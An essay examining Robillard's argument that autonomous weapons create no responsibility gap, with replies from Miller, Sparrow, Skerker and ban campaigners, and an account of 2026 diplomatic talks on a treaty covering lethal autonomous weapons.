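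Suppose ten teams each build one component of a weapon, and each accepts a 2 per cent chance that its component will cause a wrongful attack. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 18 per cent. Each team might reasonably think it had been careful, even though the weapon as a whole was far too dangerous. Robillard would say that whoever approved the weapon should have added up the risks. If that was nobody's job, he would look for responsibility among the people who organised the project. This seems a good answer in principle, but an investigator might never find out who they were or what they knew.

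*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Robillard could accept that epistemic gaps exist and deny only that the machine's autonomy produces them.

Better records would help establish who is responsible. Oimann mentions Dan Saxon's suggestion that the recording systems on autonomous drones might make it easier to establish who committed a crime. She replies that records can show who caused a harm but not who deserves blame for it. That is true, but Robillard does not infer blame from causes alone. He would use the records to find out what each person knew and could have changed.

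Oimann also objects to Köhler and others who say that somebody in the chain is always responsible. People who believe in responsibility gaps are usually asking whether the weapon's users are morally responsible for what it did, and showing that an engineer had duties when designing it does not answer this question. A rifle manufacturer's responsibility for making a safe rifle does not replace the soldier's responsibility for how he fires it. She adds that with autonomous weapons the two roles begin to merge, because developers make some of the targeting decisions that soldiers used to make. This seems to help Robillard, because a programmer who decides what the weapon will classify as an enemy vehicle has done part of the officer's job, and can be responsible for the attack as well as for the software.

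### Shared responsibility and a ban

Miller offers a way to hold many people responsible for one death without treating the group as an agent. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts confirm the report from drone footage, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

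They are jointly responsible because each acted to achieve an end they all shared. This explanation works less well for mistakes. When a weapon destroys a tractor that everyone took for a tank, nobody aimed to destroy a tractor. In such cases, Miller bases responsibility on knowledge. Leaders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm it does, and designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. This is very close to Robillard's view of weapons that are not agents.

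Someone can accept Robillard's conclusion about blame and still favour a ban. Miller agrees that there is arguably no moral responsibility gap, but he thinks states should prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation. In his view, programmers cannot give a machine a moral rule, only a physical substitute for one, such as an instruction to shoot at armed bipeds in light blue uniforms when no other bipeds are close by. He therefore wants morally competent people to stay in control, and he finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. He would permit some weapons that fire on their own while a person can still stop them, for instance against a mass attack by enemy aircraft too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

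Nathan Wood is less worried. Replying to Isaac Taylor's article on collective responsibility and artificial intelligence, Wood (2024) maintains that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. "Everything" seems too strong, since Robillard makes an exception for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) argues that people can keep both control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. On this view, responsibility depends on how an army uses the machine as well as on what kind of thing the machine is.

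### Respect for the enemy

Some critics object to autonomous weapons even when nothing has gone wrong and so nobody is to blame. In 2016, the year before Robillard's article appeared, Sparrow conceded that his argument about responsibility depended on a demanding idea of autonomy, and he relied more on an argument about respect. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argued that even in war we must treat our enemies as persons, which requires some relationship between the attacker and the person killed. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to decide that this person should die.

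Robillard's disjunction does bear on this version of the argument. If the weapon is an institution in physical form, people made the decision when they wrote its targeting rules and deployed it, and if it is an agent, it made the decision itself. Sparrow himself saw part of this difficulty. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know who is there either, and perhaps an officer who launches a robot has the same relationship to the people it kills.

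Sparrow therefore added that killing by robot is disrespectful because of what it expresses. Most people feel that it shows contempt for human life, much as mutilating a corpse does, and he thinks such shared attitudes partly determine what respect requires. Robillard's disjunction does not bear on this claim, because we can know exactly who mutilated a corpse and still think it was wrong.

Königs answers the point about respect differently. He thinks that expressing respect matters far less than saving even one life, and that a society could change its conventions if autonomous weapons behaved better than soldiers. He also suggests that an army could show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments to the people its weapons killed. The monument suggestion is weak, because a monument would not make it acceptable to mutilate the dead. But his point about saving lives is serious, especially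 if the lives saved are those of civilians.

Skerker and colleagues try to find a firmer basis for the objection in the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other as long as they follow the rules of war. They explain this as an exchange in which each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers and gains permission to attack them. But a soldier can give up this right only to someone capable of bearing duties, which a machine is not. The enemy officer cannot pass the permission on to a machine either, just as an accountant whom you allow to see your finances may not send the documents to another firm. A soldier killed by an autonomous weapon is therefore wronged, even if the weapon made no mistake and a human soldier could have killed him permissibly.

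In a footnote, they apply this to Robillard's claim that the designers are responsible for the deaths. They say soldiers have a reciprocal relationship with whoever decides to use a weapon, not with whoever designed it. Otherwise the enemy could legitimately attack a retired engineer who had worked on an aircraft thirty years earlier. But Robillard does not say that everyone responsible for a death is a legitimate target. The engineer could share the blame for a faulty aircraft and still have a right not to be attacked. Robillard also counts the officer who deploys the weapon among those responsible.

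His better reply is that their argument depends on the middle position. They accept that when a soldier fires a gun, it is the soldier who targets the enemy. But they deny that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon targets the people it kills, because the weapon has an "intermediate status" between tool and agent. If Robillard is right that no such status exists, then either the officer and the other people involved do the targeting, as they would with a gun, or the weapon is an agent to which soldiers could give up their right. The argument from respect then fails for the same reason as the argument from responsibility. But if a machine can select targets for itself without being able to bear duties, as Skerker and colleagues believe, knowing whom to blame would not remove the wrong.

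They do not claim that this wrong outweighs every benefit of using the weapons. They also acknowledge that many philosophers reject the moral equality of combatants, and say they mainly want to explain why people find killing by robots grotesque. Their argument gives someone who rejects the doctrine an explanation of that feeling but no justification for it. One of the three authors admits to not sharing the feeling, and would mind being killed by a robot no more than being killed by a terrorist.

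## Robillard's public case against banning killer robots

Robillard took his argument to general readers in two essays. He wrote *Why banning autonomous killer robots wouldn't solve anything* (2017) with the philosopher Susanne Burri for the magazine Aeon. Six weeks later, on 29 January 2018, The New York Times published his own essay, "The 'Killer Robots' Are Us". In it, he says that he too worries deeply about autonomous weapons, but he objects to the language people were using to call for a ban.

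He takes his examples of that language from an open letter and a campaign website. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and artificial intelligence companies signed the letter, which was addressed to the United Nations. They warned that wars would move faster than people can comprehend, that hackers would interfere with the weapons, and that despots and terrorists would turn them on innocent people. Robillard describes the letter as a call for a ban, whereas the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), describes it as a warning. The website belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted to prohibit "taking the human 'out-of-the-loop'" in decisions to attack.

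Robillard finds three assumptions in this language: that it is easy to identify the thing to ban, that someone can take meaningful human control out of the loop, and that a ban would make the world better overall. He thinks none of them is obvious.

### What a ban would cover

Robillard doubts that anyone can say exactly which weapons campaigners against killer robots had in mind. Landmines already select their own targets, in a sense, and so does the Harpy, an Israeli missile that searches for enemy radar and dives on it. But he points out that campaigners were less worried about these than about more sophisticated weapons for use against people. He also asks whether we would want to ban an army of people who carried out a robot's program by hand, and how we would do so.

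The landmine is an awkward example for Robillard, because most states have banned it. The 1997 convention covers mines designed to explode when a person is present, comes close or touches them. Its drafters defined the weapon by how it is set off, so they did not have to settle whether a mine chooses anyone. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise forbid attacks in which no person selects or approves the target, whatever philosophers conclude about whether the machine makes choices.

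Such a treaty would not cover Robillard's army of people following a program, and it would not need to. Courts can try soldiers who obey an unlawful order, and no army can copy its staff as easily as it copies software. These are good reasons for the law to treat people and software differently, even if both follow the same procedure.

These weapons are hard to define, though, and recent diplomacy shows this better than the thought experiment does. On 4 September 2026, after three years of sessions, a group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can recognise a target, choose it and attack it without an operator stepping in. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that this does not settle which equipment is part of the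 weapon. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The next attack may involve different equipment. Sari concludes that people cannot always determine in advance which combination is the weapon, and that equipment might count merely because it *could* contribute to an attack.

This supports Robillard's first doubt, but a treaty can avoid much of the problem by regulating what armies do. In its *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". A commander can usually tell whether an attack is aimed at people without knowing which computers belong to the weapon. The ICRC (2026) also considered the experts' draft definition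 "workable and principled", so it did not see the remaining vagueness as a reason to give up.

### Whether people can lose control

Robillard doubts the second assumption because people design a weapon's capacities and write their intentions into its software. But campaigners mean a different kind of control, and they do not deny that people build the weapons. More than 2,700 researchers had already signed a letter in 2015 asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", as one of its organisers recalls in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*.

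In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer who favours a ban, lists four conditions that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey has suggested for meaningful human control. Someone must be fully aware of the situation around a specific attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, keep the power to suspend or abort the attack, and have time to think about its significance. A programmer who finished work on an autonomous weapon two years earlier meets none of these when it fires. An officer who launches it and loses radio contact does not meet them either. In this sense people can lose control, and O'Connell says that Sharkey's standard amounts to a ban.

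Robillard's own comparisons show that losing control matters less to blame than campaigners sometimes suggest. Managers approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after engineers had warned about its seals in cold weather, and once it was in the air nobody could save it. In 2010 oil flowed from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months before anyone could stop it. The loss of control did not excuse the earlier decisions in either case. The comparisons support his view that people remain responsible, but not his doubt that they can lose control.

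His most serious charge is that the talk of lost control excuses programmers and commanders by suggesting that harm "may be morally unattributable" to them. The Campaign gives him some grounds for this. On its page *Military and killer robots*, it says it is unclear "who, if anyone" could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts, and a manufacturer's lawyer might quote that in the company's defense.

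But the Campaign presents this as a reason not to use the weapons, not as an excuse for people who do. A ban on taking humans out of the loop is directed at the people who would remove them. On the same page, the Campaign also says that people design and create technologies and are responsible for setting limits on them, which is consistent with Robillard's view.

The Campaign's best reply is that a rule requiring human control helps to keep people responsible. In March 2026, it told diplomats in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The BP case shows that this is too strong as a claim about blame, but it is more plausible as a claim about what investigators can establish. If an autonomous weapon destroyed an ambulance, investigators without such a rule would have to show that the commander took an unreasonable risk,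 and experts might disagree for years about what was reasonable. If the law required the commander to watch the attack and be able to stop it, investigators could start by checking whether the commander met those requirements.

A rule of this kind could also backfire. The Campaign itself warns that a weapon may produce more data than an operator can analyse. An operator with two seconds to approve a computer's recommendation might take the blame for an attack they had no real chance to assess. Sharkey's conditions would prevent this, but a treaty that required only a person's approval would not.

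### Whether a ban would make the world better

In the Times essay, Robillard says little about the third assumption beyond warning that a ban might remove capacities useful for "justifiable and worthy ends". The Aeon article (2017) gives examples, such as the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when other countries stood by. Burri and Robillard suggest that these countries might have intervened if they could have sent autonomous weapons, because it would be easier to win support for a humanitarian intervention that cost only money.

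The Rwanda example partly supports the argument, because Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers after ten of them were killed, so fear of casualties did affect what governments were willing to do. But militias and civilians did much of the killing, often with machetes, among people who looked like them, and it would have been very hard for a machine to tell the killers from the victims. And the benefit Burri and Robillard describe comes from keeping soldiers at a distance, which remotely piloted aircraft can also do under human control.

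The Campaign draws the opposite conclusion from the same prediction. It says that sending machines in place of troops "lowers the threshold for conflict", which would help a government that wanted to stop a genocide but also one that wanted to invade its neighbour. O'Connell objects on legal grounds that, except in self-defence, a state can use force against another only if the UN Security Council authorises it. She thinks the Council is unlikely to authorise another major intervention for the foreseeable future. Burri and Robillard would need some reason to expect that wars that are easier to start would more often be good ones.

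Their other example is a self-driving car. Even if every army obeyed a ban, they say, someone could reprogram such a car to run over pedestrians instead of avoiding them. To stop crude weapons like this, armies might then need the sophisticated ones they had given up.

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* makes the related argument that terrorist attacks and oppression by despots are already illegal, so another treaty would do little to change the behaviour of people who ignore the law. A ban would not stop every terrorist, but it can affect whether armies buy weapons in large numbers, train people to use them and sell them abroad. The landmine convention did not have to stop every militia from burying homemade mines to be worthwhile. Governments may still abandon such treaties when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did when they left the convention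 because of the danger from Russia.

Burri and Robillard's argument about defence is a reasonable objection to some bans, but not to all of them. The ICRC's proposed prohibition on targeting people would still let an army use autonomous weapons against incoming missiles. It would also permit uncrewed fighters that attack enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic, the example *Burden of Proof* relies on most, as long as attacking a crewed aircraft does not count as targeting the crew. But the ICRC also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A reprogrammed family car is a military target only because of how someone is using it, so under that restriction a person would have to select it, perhaps too late.

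### Whether a ban needs a responsibility gap

There could still be a case for banning killer robots even if there is no responsibility gap. Robillard does not say otherwise, though a reader might infer it from the journal article and the newspaper essay together. The soldiers who laid a minefield and the officers who ordered them to are responsible for it, but states still banned mines because they go on killing civilians for decades. Seumas Miller likewise thinks there is arguably no gap and still wants a prohibition.

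Robillard writes that autonomous weapons raise "the very same" deep moral issues as conventional warfare. Even if he is right, a ban could still be justified, since governments have long prohibited particular weapons and methods in conventional warfare. Classifying the founders' fears about despots and hackers as fears of abuse does not rule out a ban either, because a weapon that is acceptable in principle may be so easy to abuse that the world would be better off without it.

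The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus treats responsibility gaps as only one of three prominent ethical arguments for prohibition, alongside human dignity and the replacement of human agency by artificial agency. Leveringhaus thinks some of these arguments fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones, but finds autonomous weapons problematic at present because they are unpredictable. O'Connell also relies on unpredictability. She imagines a weapon sent to attack members of the Islamic State that "learns" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran because the Iranian authorities list them as terrorists in their data. Her example assumes that the weapon keeps learning after its release. An army could freeze the software beforehand, so the example gives a reason to prohibit only some designs.

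Her argument from dignity is harder to answer with better engineering. She compares killing by machine to the automated slaughter of cattle and argues that a person with a conscience must be present when someone decides to take a human life. Readers may doubt that a frightened soldier's presence does much for the dignity of the person he shoots, but the argument does not depend on whether anyone is to blame.

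There is also a practical reason to want a person present. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of an American nuclear attack was false, and the Campaign cites him to show the importance of human decisions. Petrov was valuable because he could disbelieve the computer, not because he could have been punished afterwards.

Even if someone is always morally responsible for what these weapons do, the law may sometimes hold no one responsible. Courts usually convict people of war crimes only for what they did with intent and knowledge, so a careless programmer might deserve blame for a massacre without being guilty of a war crime. A treaty could give states and officers clearer duties. Robillard ends his essay by appealing to individual conscience, saying that the "off switch" is in each of us. But an appeal to conscience does not rule out a law, and if people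 are responsible for what these weapons do, that is a reason to make rules for those people.

Robillard later wrote a chapter, "The ethics of weaponized AI", for *The Oxford handbook of digital ethics* (2024), edited by Carissa Véliz. His view of responsibility seems unchanged, since his 2025 post for the Naval Academy defends the same disjunction.

### The wording governments are negotiating

Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a promise of binding rules. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to start negotiating rules immediately. Decisions require consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a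 machine accountable’*. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Robillard's complaint about language that excuses people hardly applies to the text under discussion, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). In it, government experts provisionally agreed that the laws of war impose obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines", and that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This is stricter than Robillard's view, because he would hold a machine responsible if it were a genuine agent. His complaint applies better to governments that want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, a position the chair of the talks described in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

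The experts' draft also replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the choice of term as secondary. The organisation wants an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control, whereas the December 2025 draft only tells states to ensure it. "Context-appropriate" leaves open whether a person must monitor each attack or may just set limits on the weapon's targets, area and time before launching it.
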